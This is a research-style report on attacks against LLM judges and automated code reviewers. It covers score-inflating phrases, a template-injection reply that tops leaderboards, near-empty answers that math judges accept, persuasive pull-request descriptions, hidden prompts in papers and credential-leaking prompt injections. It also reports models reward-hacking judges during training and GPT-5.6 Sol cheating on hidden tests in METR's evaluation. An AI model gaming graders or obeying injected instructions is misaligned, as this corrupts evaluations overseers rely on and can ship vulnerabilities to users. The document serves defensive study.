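Raina, Liusie and Gales (2024), in *Is LLM-as-a-Judge Robust?*, looked for short phrases that would raise the score of any text. They ran the search on FlanT5-xl, a small model with 3 billion parameters. They added each word in an English word list to the end of some sample texts and kept the one that raised the average score most. They then chose a second word in the same way, and so on.

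Adding four words raised the average score FlanT5-xl gave news summaries from 3.73 to 4.74 out of 5, and the average it gave chatbot replies from 2.93 to 4.63. Comparisons were much harder to influence, with the best four-word phrase raising a text's average win rate only from 50% to 57%. Raina and colleagues suggest this is because the phrase has to work whatever the other text is. However, comparing every pair of 16 summaries in both orders takes 240 runs of the judge, while scoring them takes 16.

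An attacker without access to the real judge can hope that a phrase found on FlanT5-xl also works on that judge. For chatbot replies, phrases that raised the score for continuing the conversation well also worked on Llama 2, Mistral and GPT-3.5. Phrases meant to raise the overall quality score worked less well on the stronger models, and the results for summaries were mixed.

Raina and colleagues also tried to detect the phrases by measuring how improbable each text was. They describe this as fairly effective. On summaries, the detector's F1 was between about 0.70 and 0.74, but half the test texts contained a phrase, so a detector that flagged everything would have scored 0.67.

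Newer language-model judges are also sensitive to wording. Gal (2026), in *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community*, used a language model to reword the abstracts of research papers without changing their scientific content. The strongest version of this attack succeeded about 38% of the time, and more than half the time when the original AI review had recommended rejection. It raised the average rating by 1.31 points out of 10 with Gemini 3 Flash as the reviewer and by 0.88 with GPT 5.4 Mini. The attacker didn't need to know which model would review the paper, and rewording a ten-page submission took about five minutes and cost $1.

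### A constant reply that topped the leaderboards

A high leaderboard ranking gives a chatbot's developer free publicity and so a reason to cheat. Zheng and colleagues used "null models", programs that give the same reply to every question, to test how far cheating could go. A person would never prefer such a reply to a real answer.

Simple persuasion didn't work. Replies that praised themselves or told the judge to choose them won less than 1% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2.0, where the judge was a version of GPT-4 from November 2023. Zheng and colleagues then wrote a reply that imitated the judge's template. It worked in three steps:

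1. The reply closes the quotation marks that the template puts around it, so that whatever follows looks like part of the template.

2. It tells the judge to ignore the answers above and supplies a new question, "Output nothing", with two new answers, both of them empty.

3. The two empty answers are equally good, so the judge falls back on its habit of preferring the first. The attacker has labelled that one with the name of the null model.

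The reply also works if the leaderboard swaps the order of the answers. Zheng and colleagues made the reply more effective by adding a prefix of apparently meaningless text. They found the prefix by making random changes and keeping those that worked best on GPT-4, using public questions from another dataset because a leaderboard's own questions might be secret.

| Leaderboard | Best verified model | Constant reply | Constant reply with prefix |
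|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (win rate, adjusted for length) | 57.5% | 76.8% | 86.5% |
| Arena-Hard-Auto (win rate) | 82.6% | 67.2% | 83.0% |
| MT-Bench (score out of 10) | 8.96 | 7.75 | 9.55 |

The AlpacaEval figures are higher partly because that leaderboard corrects for judges' preference for long answers, and this reply was short. Without the correction, the reply's win rate was 76.9%, about the same as the best model's on the leaderboard's unverified list.

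When Llama 3 was the judge, the reply almost never won without a prefix, but it won about 95% of the time with one, after the length correction. Zheng and colleagues suggest that Llama 3 was harder to fool without the prefix because it was worse at following instructions, including the attacker's.

Keeping the template secret did not help much. When Zheng and colleagues searched for the prefix using only paraphrases of the template, the reply still won 92.1% of comparisons under the real template. A filter for improbable text also failed to catch the version of the reply that had no prefix, but anyone who read a few of the null model's replies would have noticed the cheating.

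Newer judges may well resist this particular reply, but they still read the template and the answer as one text, and adaptive prompt injections have worked on models much newer than GPT-4. The survey *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes another attack, in which the attacker gets a chatbot to put emojis in its harmful replies. The emojis change how the judge splits the words into tokens, and the judge may then fail to recognise the content as harmful.

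### Empty answers that judges mark correct

Developers who train models on mathematics often use a judge that compares each answer with a reference answer and replies "yes" or "no". Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, found a flaw in such judges when one of their training runs collapsed. The model being trained had stopped solving problems and wrote only openings such as "Solution" or "Thought process:", which the judge, Qwen2.5-72B, kept marking as correct.

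They then tested a range of judges on ten nearly empty answers, including a blank space and a colon, to questions from five test sets. The table shows how often some of the judges accepted these answers. The worst case is the highest acceptance rate for any one answer on any one test set.

| Judge | Accepted on average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% |
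| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| General-Verifier (trained to grade) | 9.7% | 87.0% |
| GPT-o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |
| Master-RM-7B (retrained) | 0.1% | 2.9% |

Claude 4 Sonnet did worst when the answer was a single blank space, which it marked correct for 57.7% of the problems in MATH, a set of high-school competition questions.

The survey attributes such errors to judges solving the problem themselves instead of assessing the answer they were given. An experiment by Zhao and colleagues supports this explanation. When they left the question out of the template, so that Qwen2.5-72B saw only the answer and the reference, its average acceptance rate fell from 78.7% to 2.8% on MATH and from 87.6% to 0% on school arithmetic. It fell much less on general reasoning questions, from 62.3% to 50.1%, and a judge often needs to see those questions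 anyway.

Having the judge reason step by step and taking a majority of five votes did not reliably help. This lowered the average for Qwen2.5-72B from 66.8% to 50.9% but raised it for the smaller Qwen2.5-7B from 12.6% to 40.4%.

To fix this, Zhao and colleagues retrained the judge. They took 20,000 solutions written by a language model, kept only the first sentence of each, labelled these as wrong and added them to 160,000 ordinary examples. The resulting judge, Master-RM, almost never accepted the ten empty answers, although none of them were in its training data. The 7-billion-parameter version also agreed with human graders as closely as GPT-4o did, so it had not simply learned to reject more answers.

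Zhao and colleagues had chosen the ten answers by hand, however. Li, Wu and Liu (2025), in *AdvJudge-Zero*, automated the search. A yes-or-no judge computes a score z for each possible next word, and it accepts an answer if

z(No) − z(Yes) < 0

Their program used a judge to find the words most likely to begin a solution, extended them to strings of up to seven tokens, and kept any string that made this difference negative. A model might therefore write these strings on its own during training.

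On each of four test sets, at least one of the strings fooled Master-RM on 2.3% to 9.6% of the problems. Against six general-purpose judges, at least one string worked on over 90% of the problems in 22 of 24 combinations of judge and test set. Li and colleagues found these strings using judges other than Master-RM, so a search aimed at Master-RM itself might fool it more often.

The 90% figure exaggerates the practical danger, since it counts a success if any of up to several hundred strings works. The median success rate for a single string was about 30%. In those tests, the strings also replaced the whole answer. When Li and colleagues instead added them to the end of a wrong solution, the strings fooled the Qwen and Gemma judges at most 23% of the time and never fooled Master-RM. Still, some of the replacements that worked were very ordinary, such as the single word "Okay," which Qwen3-30B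 accepted in place of 85% of the wrong answers to MATH problems.

A newer judge can reject nearly all short answers that contain no real solution and still have a weak spot. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) tested 14 such answers on Qwen3.6-35B, a model released in 2026, which accepted essentially only one.

### How training finds a judge's errors

Nobody attacked the judge in the training run that collapsed. In this kind of training, the model writes several answers to each problem, the judge marks them, and the training program makes the rewarded answers more likely, whether or not the judge was right. Since the model writes many thousands of answers, it may produce a string that the judge wrongly accepts, and the reward then makes it write that string more often.

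Lyu and colleagues studied which errors a model finds first. They argue that this depends on a quantity they call exposure:

exposure = answers per step × share that follow the pattern × share of those that the judge accepts

Suppose the model writes 256 answers per step, and 2% of them are just an opening brace, "{". If the judge accepts 60% of those, the pattern earns about three rewards per step. A pattern that the judge would always accept earns none if the model never writes it.

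The difficulty of the problems also matters. The training method they used, GRPO, compares each answer with the others in its group:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

An accepted answer's advantage is about 2.5 if it is the only one of eight that the judge accepts, but about 0.35 if the judge accepts seven. A false acceptance therefore has seven times as much influence when the model otherwise fails the problem as when it nearly always solves it.

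Lyu and colleagues tested this by training a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, against seven judges. The model rarely wrote near-empty answers on its own (19 out of 174,760), so they first taught it to write 14 kinds of near-empty answer at different rates. The model learned to exploit the judge in 12 of 21 runs on hard problems and in none on easy problems. In all 12 runs, the pattern it exploited first was the one with the highest exposure. The judge's error rate alone would have predicted the first pattern in only six of those runs.

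Lyu and colleagues tested one judge that was more accurate than another on ordinary answers, 97.9% against 93.3%, but the model exploited the more accurate judge in all three runs on hard problems and exploited the other in only one. A high score on a standard test of judges is therefore weak evidence that a judge is safe to train against. In four further runs, they simulated a patch by adding a fixed rule that rejected one pattern, and the model exploited a different pattern each time.

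A model that had not been taught the patterns did not exploit the judge within 300 steps, so a judge's errors don't always ruin training. But Li and colleagues saw exploitation without such teaching. With Qwen3-30B as the judge, training collapsed in five of ten runs on MATH and three of ten on school arithmetic. No runs collapsed after they retrained the judge on the strings their search had found, although exploitation persisted when they trained a larger model or used a different judge.

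### Rules that reject correct answers

A developer can avoid these attacks by grading with a fixed rule, such as a program that extracts the final answer and compares it with the reference. Such a rule would never accept "Thought process:" as the answer to a sum, but it may reject correct answers in an unexpected form. If the reference is x(x + 1), a program that compares the characters rejects the equivalent x² + x. Better programs do some algebra first, but they still have to find the answer in the text and recognise its format.

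Zhao and colleagues compared a rule-based program, Math-Verify, with language models on VerifyBench, a set of answers that people have marked as right or wrong. The answers include numbers, expressions, multiple-choice letters and text. Math-Verify judged 67.0% of them correctly, compared with 94.5% for Master-RM-7B and 95.7% for GPT-o1. The gap was smaller on a harder version, where Math-Verify scored 76.0%, Master-RM-7B 84.4% and GPT-o1 88.8%. Math-Verify also beat some judges trained specifically for grading on that version.

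Rules grade much more accurately when the developer can control the answer format. Lyu and colleagues needed a grader that the model in training couldn't fool, so they could detect when the model was exploiting the judge. They used only problems whose answers are whole numbers, had a rule check the number that the model put in a box, and compared the rule's verdicts on 200 answers with their own. The rule made five errors, all of them rejections of correct answers that the model hadn't put in a box.

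An occasional false rejection of this kind does little harm in training, since the model mostly learns to use the box. False rejections matter more on a leaderboard, where a good model can lose points for its formatting, or when a rule consistently rejects a whole type of correct answer.

A developer could combine the two approaches by applying the rule first and asking the judge only about the answers that the rule rejects. This would recover many of the correct answers that the rule rejected, but every near-empty answer would also go to the judge, which might accept it. For tasks such as summarising a report, there may be no reference answer for a rule to use.

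### When a model cheats on the test

Rule-based graders have their own weaknesses. They often grade software tasks by running tests on the submitted code, and a capable model can attack the tests instead of doing the task.

In June 2026 METR (2026), an organisation that measures the capabilities of AI systems, tried to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that the model completes half the time. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any public model it had tested in the same set-up. In one task, the model put code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer.

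The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR treated these attempts:

| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | – |

METR doesn't consider any of these estimates robust. Counting cheating as failure may underestimate the model's ability, because it might have solved some of those tasks honestly. Discarding the cheating attempts left no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. The 270-hour estimate is also far beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks.

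People use such estimates to decide whether a model is dangerous. METR concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research, but it had to rely on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI supplied, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities.

A judge model could review the record of each task for signs of cheating or failure, but judges are least reliable on long tasks. *OSReward* (2026) tested judges that use screenshots to decide whether an AI agent has completed a computer task, and found that 88% of their errors were false acceptances. Accuracy fell from 76% to 57% on tasks with more than 16 steps, because the judges saw only the last five screenshots and couldn't confirm that the agent had done everything it should have.

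### Hidden instructions in research papers

In July 2025 the newspaper Nikkei Asia reported that some scientists were hiding instructions to AI reviewers in their papers. Superinteressante's *Cientistas ocultam comandos de IA em artigos para obter boas avaliações* reports that the papers came from 14 institutions in eight countries, and that the journal Nature found hidden instructions in at least 18 studies. The scientists used white or tiny letters, which a human reader overlooks but a language model receives with the rest of the text. One paper had 186 words of instructions in the space after a full stop, telling the reviewer to stress the paper's exceptional strengths and play down any weaknesses as minor and easy to fix.

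This is a simple prompt injection, and it works only if a reviewer gives the paper to a language model. James Heathers, who investigates errors and fraud in research, told Nature that the authors were trying to use other people's dishonesty as a weapon.

By 2026 conference organisers were using the same trick to catch reviewers who broke rules on AI use. The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) requires authors to review other submissions. Its organisers hid instructions in every paper telling language models to include certain phrases in the review, then searched the reviews for those phrases. Semafor's *AI conference rejects papers over AI use* reports that they caught about 2% of authors breaking the rules and rejected their papers.

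NeurIPS, another large machine learning conference, did something similar for its December 2026 meeting. It bans reviewers from uploading papers to chatbots because this breaches confidentiality. The Scientist's *A Trap for AI Use in Peer Reviews Sparks Controversy* (2026) reports that several reviewers objected. Sören Auer, a computer scientist in Hannover, saw hidden text when he converted a paper to a Word document. He assumed the authors had put it there and initially rejected the paper. He withdrew his objection only after finding hidden text in a second paper. The organisers told reviewers who noticed the text not to penalise the papers, but others may have rejected papers without asking. Auer's experience suggests that a careful reviewer could find and delete the text before using a chatbot.

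The trap catches reviewers who use AI, but it doesn't stop authors from hiding instructions of their own. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* (2026) reported in November that such prompts had appeared in published papers. Tomorrow's Publisher's *Retracted paper exposes how hidden prompts can sway AI peer review* (2026) describes one such paper, published in a biomedical engineering journal. The publisher, Taylor & Francis, retracted the paper after its authors confirmed that they had inserted instructions for an AI reviewer.

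Publishers could catch much of this by comparing the text a page displays with the text a program extracts from the file. That check would not detect Gal's reworded abstracts, which contain no hidden text and look like ordinary editing.

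## Automated code review in place of a human reviewer

Developers usually propose a change to a program as a pull request, which somebody reviews before it is merged into the main code. The reviewer used to be another developer, but is now often a language model. GitHub, a website where developers store and share code, announced the scale of its own review service in *60 million Copilot code reviews and counting*. These reviewers are judge models too, but their false acceptances can do more harm than an incorrect leaderboard ranking, because a vulnerability in an accepted change may reach everyone who uses the program.

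### From a proposed change to a merge

A pull request contains a title, a description, the code changes and a message for each commit (a saved step in the work). Opening one typically starts a temporary machine that copies the repository and runs the reviewer. The model receives the changes and the accompanying text, and can usually read other files and search the project's history. *When AI Agrees Too Much* (Alexopoulos, Alexopoulos and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes general coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code, which each project configures with its own instructions, from specialised services such as CodeRabbit.

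Many systems also run analysis tools with fixed rules. CodeQL, for example, builds a model of the code and searches it for patterns that indicate vulnerabilities (Help Net Security, *GitHub scans the code your pull request never touched*, 2026).

Cloudflare's *Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026) describes a system that runs up to seven model reviewers on each change, each specialising in an area such as security, performance or documentation. A coordinating model removes duplicate findings, decides how serious the rest are and posts a single comment. The system approves changes it considers clean and blocks those with serious problems.

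Other systems have less power. Anthropic's Claude Code Review posts comments but never approves a change, according to Help Net Security's *New Claude tool uses AI agents to find bugs in pull requests* (2026). GitHub's Copilot could also only comment until September 2026. Administrators can now let its approval count towards the number a repository requires, according to GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026). The option is off by default and can be restricted to certain files, and any new commit cancels the approval.

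### Descriptions that change the verdict

Alexopoulos and colleagues first tested whether a model's assessment of code depends on what the prompt says about it. They gave six models 247 files with known vulnerabilities and 250 repaired files, sometimes with a neutral prompt and sometimes with one saying the code did not have that type of vulnerability.

| Model | Vulnerable files flagged, neutral prompt | Vulnerable files flagged, told they were secure | Repaired files flagged, neutral prompt |
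|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 97.2% | 3.6% | 96.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 68.4% | 8.5% | 68.4% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.8% | 53.8% | 95.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 97.4% | 75.5% | 95.7% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 95.5% | 79.4% | 92.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 95.7% | 88.8% | 88.0% |

The high figures for the neutral prompt are misleading because the models flagged repaired files almost as often as vulnerable ones. In a sample of the flagged repaired files, about a quarter of the alarms identified other real bugs, and the rest were false. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites a study of eight models by Shahriar and colleagues, who concluded that such cues mainly change how readily a model flags code, not how well it tells safe code from unsafe.

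An outsider can't normally change the reviewer's prompt but can write the pull request's description. Alexopoulos and colleagues therefore tested attacks through the description on private copies of 20 real projects that used Claude Code or CodeRabbit. Each of their 33 pull requests undid an earlier security fix. With a plain description, Claude Code rejected 16 of its 17 pull requests and CodeRabbit rejected 13 of its 16. CodeRabbit accepted the other three because of a bug in its own software.

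Crude persuasion, such as claiming that an expert had written the code, didn't help and sometimes made the reviewer more suspicious. The researchers then had a language model write a detailed argument for each change and revise it in response to the reviewer's objections, up to ten times. Claude Code eventually accepted all 17 changes, and CodeRabbit accepted 15 of 16. Each attempt cost less than $2. One description contained a false proof that a security bypass was "mathematically impossible", and the reviewer gave the change 10 out of 10 for security. In another case, CodeRabbit searched the code for text that would indicate a safeguard, and it cleared the change after the attacker added that text in a comment.

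When the researchers repeated the review of each accepted change five times, Claude Code accepted it again 76% of the time and CodeRabbit 66%. A change that passes review in an attacker's private copy could therefore still be rejected in the real project.

Attacks had much weaker effects in other tests. *Trusting the Tool* mentions an experiment by Thornton on 100 samples in which misleading comments had no significant effect on leading models. Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Code Revision Attacks on AI Pull Request Reviewers*, repeated three text-based attacks on newer models. One was the attack by Alexopoulos and colleagues, and another, from *ALIBI* (2026), adds comments with fabricated security claims. The repeat tests used 159 known vulnerabilities and allowed five submissions for each. An attack counted as a success only if the reviewer approved code that the researchers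 could still exploit.

| What the attacker wrote or changed | Success against Claude Sonnet 5 | Success against GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Description, five independent versions | 4.4% | 1.3% |
| Description, revised after each rejection | 8.2% | 1.3% |
| Code comments, revised after each rejection | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| The code itself, revised after each rejection | 20.8% | 15.7% |
| Code, description and replies to the reviewer | 44.0% | – |

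Revised descriptions did much worse here against the Claude reviewer than they had against Claude Code. The smaller number of submissions can't explain this, since all 17 of the earlier successes had needed four revisions or fewer. Newer models may be harder to persuade. It may also have helped that the reviewers could run the code this time, which Alexopoulos and colleagues had not allowed Claude Code to do.

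### Fixing only what the reviewer noticed

Gong and colleagues' own attack changes the code instead of arguing for it. When the reviewer raises a problem, the attacker fixes it but keeps the vulnerability exploitable in another way. For example, one pull request for SEND, a package that serves files over the web, let users reach files outside the intended folder. The attacker added the stricter file path check that the reviewer asked for, and the reviewer tested it and approved the change. Users could still reach files outside the folder through symbolic links, which are folder entries that point to files elsewhere.

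The reviewer's explanations helped the attacker, much as a spam filter's verdicts helped Lowd and Meek find good words. Against Sonnet 5, the attack succeeded 11.9% of the time when the attacker saw only the verdict, 15.7% when it also saw the lines the reviewer flagged, and 20.8% when it saw the full explanation. But hiding explanations would also hurt honest contributors. Gong and colleagues cite a study in which a coding agent fixed 8% of rejected changes without an explanation and 21% with one.

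Combining the two methods worked best. An attacker who could also edit the description and reply to the reviewer succeeded 44% of the time, because a partial fix made the false explanation more believable. In one case, the reviewer accepted a claim that a fix also covered nested data, and did not trace the code that would have disproved it.

### Flaws missed without an attacker

Automated reviewers also miss many bugs that nobody tried to hide. Help Net Security's *GitHub Copilot brings multiple AI reviewers to the same code change* (2026) gives GitHub's estimates for three versions of its service, each combining several reviewers.

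| Version | Issues caught | Issues missed | Median cost per review | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lite | 57% | 43% | $0.19 | About 4 minutes |
| Balanced | 61% | 39% | $1.18 | About 4 minutes |
| Max | 67% | 33% | $7.90 | 12 minutes |

GitHub was testing its own product. It tested Max only on internal changes at GitHub and Microsoft, so the three versions may have reviewed different kinds of code. But even the most expensive version missed a third of the issues.

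GitHub also has a benchmark called ReviewBench, which contains 219 pull requests from 187 public repositories. Help Net Security's *GitHub’s ReviewBench puts AI code reviewers to the test* (2026) explains that its list of known issues comes from human reviewers, later corrections, analysis tools and AI models. The best single-model set-up caught 61.3% of the critical bugs. The real share is probably lower, since the list can't include bugs that none of these sources found.

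Gong and colleagues' experiment gives a lower miss rate for known vulnerabilities. The first submission in each attack reintroduced an old vulnerability with a neutral description, and Sonnet 5 approved 10 of these 159 submissions (6.3%). But a rejection counts as a catch even if the reviewer's reason is unrelated to the vulnerability. Alexopoulos and colleagues checked the reasons that six models gave for flagging vulnerable files, and for five of the six, most flags were for something other than the known vulnerability.

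Models seem to miss some problems because they aren't asked the right question. Vagabond Research's *The Bug That Shipped*, a blog post, tested five models on code the models had written. Only 13% of the time did they catch critical problems that would appear in production, but they always identified them when asked what could break in production. They approved, for example, a program that waits and retries after a failed request, without noticing that a thousand copies would all retry at the same moment. This is one developer's test of ten kinds of failure, and a model may be worse at reviewing its own code than somebody else's.

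### When the reviewer holds the keys

An attacker may target an automated reviewer for its access to something more valuable than the verdict. In January 2025, researchers at Kudelski Security told CodeRabbit that they had used a pull request to run their own code on its servers. *How We Exploited CodeRabbit* (Amiet, 2025) reports that this exposed CodeRabbit's passwords and keys and gave the researchers read and write access to a million repositories, including private ones.

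The attack exploited RuboCop, an ordinary analysis tool for Ruby programs that CodeRabbit ran, rather than the language model. RuboCop followed settings in a file that came with the submitted code. According to a passage from Amiet's account quoted on Hacker News' *How we exploited CodeRabbit*, CodeRabbit's review warned of a critical security risk in the pull request while its server was running the code. The warning was correct but did not stop the attack.

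CodeRabbit says it fixed the flaw before anyone could exploit it maliciously. BeyondMachines' *CodeRabbit patches remote code execution flaw exposing repositories* advises developers of similar services to run submitted code in an isolated environment, so that a compromised tool can't reach anything else. Kudelski Security also obtained a key with write access from another review tool, Qodo Merge. Conference Intel's *Hack to the Future* reports that Kudelski found vulnerabilities in every one of the more than a dozen AI developer tools it examined.

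In the best-documented case from 2026, Microsoft (2026) found that text in a pull request or comment could lead the language model in Anthropic's Claude Code GitHub Action to reveal credentials. This software runs Claude Code automatically on GitHub, and Alexopoulos and colleagues describe it as the most popular tool of its kind. It removed credentials from the environment of the commands it ran, but its file-reading tool lacked the same protection and could read them from a system file. This exposed the project's key for Anthropic's models and potentially any other credentials on the machine. Anthropic blocked access to such files in version 2.1.128. Microsoft started its research after seeing prompt injection attempts in public repositories.

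Techzine's *AI agents on GitHub leak API keys via prompt injection* describes how Aonan Guan and researchers at Johns Hopkins University obtained credentials from Anthropic, Google and GitHub agents. Anthropic's software had inserted the pull request's title into the model's main instructions, a flaw the company rated 9.4 out of 10 for severity. GitHub's agent had a filter for sensitive variables, a scanner for secrets and a network firewall. Guan got past all three, partly because the filter covered the commands the agent ran but not the program that started them.

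### How well people review

To compare human and automated reviewers fairly, researchers would have to give both the same code changes. Gong and colleagues tested only models, and GitHub's published figures also cover only models. Alexopoulos and colleagues expect that their persuasive descriptions would make people suspicious, but they didn't test this. So it is unclear whether a typical developer would miss more issues or fewer than GitHub's best version, which misses a third.

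Human reviewers also miss some attacks. Alexopoulos and colleagues cite a University of Minnesota experiment in which some deliberately flawed changes got through human review of the Linux kernel. They also cite the backdoor in XZ Utils, a widely used compression program, which came from a trusted maintainer. But people may know about past failures and informal rules that aren't written in the repository, so they can catch problems that a model can't recognise.

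Human review also gets worse when reviewers have too much to review. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) used records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests to study a software company whose chief technology officer asked engineers in June 2025 to double the number of pull requests they merged. By April 2026, output per developer had roughly doubled and AI tools had written about 90% of the pull requests. Each reviewer handled about twice as many as before, and within months of the announcement, automated reviews covered more pull requests than human reviews. Human reviewers also increasingly approved changes without commenting.

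The share of changes that developers later reverted stayed flat, as did the rate of later fixes. These results are encouraging for ordinary bugs, although with twice as many changes, a flat rate still means about twice as many reverts. They are much weaker evidence about security, because developers can only revert a vulnerability after somebody notices it. He and colleagues also studied only one company, which they chose partly because conditions there were unusually favourable for AI tools.

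Broader data also suggest that reviewers are paying less attention. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined 54,000 to 162,000 merged pull requests per quarter. Human reviewers wrote fewer comments per thousand lines over time, even on changes with no sign of AI use. AI-written changes were also less likely to get a human review, by a median of 8.1 percentage points, but this gap disappeared when the study weighted the results by contributor, so a few very productive contributors may explain it.

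However, *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-written code than for human-written code, so at least some reviewers are spending more effort on it. Automated review can also cover code that people already had little time to review. After Anthropic introduced its tool internally, the share of its pull requests with substantive comments rose from 16% to 54%, according to ITPro's *Anthropic says ‘code review has become a bottleneck’*.

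People may also defer to the automated verdict. Every Copilot review now includes an assessment of whether the change is ready to approve, and a busy developer who sees a positive one may not look much further. The number of silent approvals grew in He and colleagues' data, which is consistent with deference, but those reviewers also had twice as much to read, so overwork could also explain the increase.

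### Why a second check may add little

If one check misses 5% of flawed changes, adding another that also misses 5% seems to solve most of the problem. The share that gets past both is

share missed by both = share missed by the first × share of those that the second also misses

If two checks each miss 5% of flawed changes and are independent, the second misses 5% of what the first missed. Together they miss 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25%, or 25 out of 10,000 flawed changes. If the second misses half of what the first missed, together they miss 0.05 × 0.5 = 2.5%, or 250 out of 10,000. Testing each check separately would not reveal the difference, because each still misses 5% on its own.

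A developer's review can be a weak second check simply because the developer defers to the automated reviewer. Suppose each would miss 5% of flaws when reading carefully, but the developer reads only half of the changes that the automated reviewer has approved and accepts the rest on trust. Even if the two make independent mistakes whenever the developer reads the code, the developer misses 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 52.5% of the flaws that the automated reviewer let through. Together they miss 0.05 × 0.525, or about 2.6%, of all flaws.

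In Shahriar and colleagues' experiments, all eight models were susceptible to cues such as a note that an automated analysis had marked the code "SAFE". A second model that sees the first one's verdict is therefore not an independent check. Even if the second model doesn't see the verdict, similar training may cause both models to miss the same flaws, and the same misleading description may fool them both.

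Gong and colleagues' results allow a rough test of independence. They tried four stronger reviewers on the 33 attacks that had fooled Sonnet 5 when it had its usual instructions. The fifth row shows a reviewer that received a working exploit to run, which a real project would rarely have for a new vulnerability.

| Reviewer | Attacks caught (of 33) | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| A stronger model, Claude Fable 5.1 | 18 | $96 |
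| Sonnet 5 with required static analysis | 20 | $50 |
| Sonnet 5, rechecking the whole change every round | 22 | $53 |
| Sonnet 5, looking for the underlying cause | 23 | $52 |
| Sonnet 5 with a working exploit | 29 | $73 |

If the first four reviewers made independent mistakes, all four would miss the same attack in about 0.6 of the 33 cases (1.8%). They actually all missed three. These numbers are small. Each reviewer also faced the attacker separately, so an attacker who had to satisfy all four at once might do better or worse. Combining the reviewers would still help a lot, since the best of the four missed ten attacks by itself.

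The table probably overstates how much each reviewer improves on the usual one, because Gong and colleagues selected attacks that had already succeeded once, and some might have failed on a second attempt even without a new defence. The extra checks caused no false rejections in this test. All the reviewers approved the developers' genuine fixes for the same 33 vulnerabilities.

GitHub got a modest gain from combining models. On ReviewBench, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 together missed 33.8% of critical bugs, compared with 38.7% for the best single-model set-up. Two independent reviewers that each missed 38.7% would together miss only about 15%. But this comparison is somewhat unfair to the pair, because both set-ups had a budget of $3 per review, which the pair had to split between two models.

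An attacker can also make the checks fail together by searching for a code change that passes all of them. Having a private copy of the reviewers makes this easier, and so does being able to retry without penalty, which also helps against a single check.

### Limiting the damage

Least privilege means giving a program only the access it needs. @IT's *AIが書いたコード「問題なさそう」こそ本当は危ない GitHubが警告する“地雷”の正体* (2026) summarises GitHub's advice, which includes read-only permissions by default, separating code analysis from command execution, and never running a model's output directly. Least privilege is the most dependable protection against credential theft because it works even when an attacker has completely fooled the model. It would also have limited the CodeRabbit attack, in which the model's judgement didn't matter. But it doesn't make the verdict more accurate, and if an approval triggers an automatic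 merge, a reviewer with read-only access can still let a vulnerability into the program.

Developers can also keep the contributor's text separate from the reviewer's instructions. At a minimum, this means keeping the title out of the main prompt, where Anthropic's software inserted it. *ALIBI* found that isolating code from its comments worked better than warning the model not to trust them. When Alexopoulos and colleagues removed the description, commit messages and comments, the reviewers again rejected every change they had rejected before the attack.

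Removing this text deprives reviewers of honest descriptions, which help them understand the purpose of a change. Comparing a description with the code can also expose a false claim, as when Claude Code detected that a supposed security improvement removed protection. A project could run one review with the text and another without it, then send any change on which they disagree to a person, although neither group tested this. None of these measures would stop Gong and colleagues' main attack, which changes only the code.

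For sensitive changes, a project can require a person's approval as well. GitHub's restriction by file path makes this fairly easy for login systems, payment code or the settings of the reviewer itself. It is harder to decide what counts as sensitive, since a function that serves ordinary files can also expose private ones. If the list is too long, reviewers will be overloaded, as people are when a certifier abstains too often and leaves them to handle those cases. Alexopoulos and colleagues suggest also deciding by contributor, and not using automated security reviews for those the project doesn't trust, because a positive verdict may create false confidence.

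Varied checks are most useful when they rely on different kinds of evidence. Help Net Security's *GitHub Copilot CLI gets a second-opinion feature built on cross-model review* (2026) describes a feature that has a GPT model review a Claude model's work, on the theory that different training leads to different mistakes. The feature improved results on coding tasks, but both models still read the same code and can accept the same false explanation.

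A misleading description of a code change doesn't affect the result of a test that runs the program. In Gong and colleagues' experiment, the reviewer with a working exploit did better than any other, and a project can gain a similar advantage by keeping an automatic test for every vulnerability it has fixed. Such a test would catch a simple reversal of an old fix, which is how all of these attacks began, but it gives less protection once the attacker changes the code further. Four of the 33 attacks succeeded even against the reviewer with the exploit, in some cases because the exploit didn't cover the route the attacker had left open.
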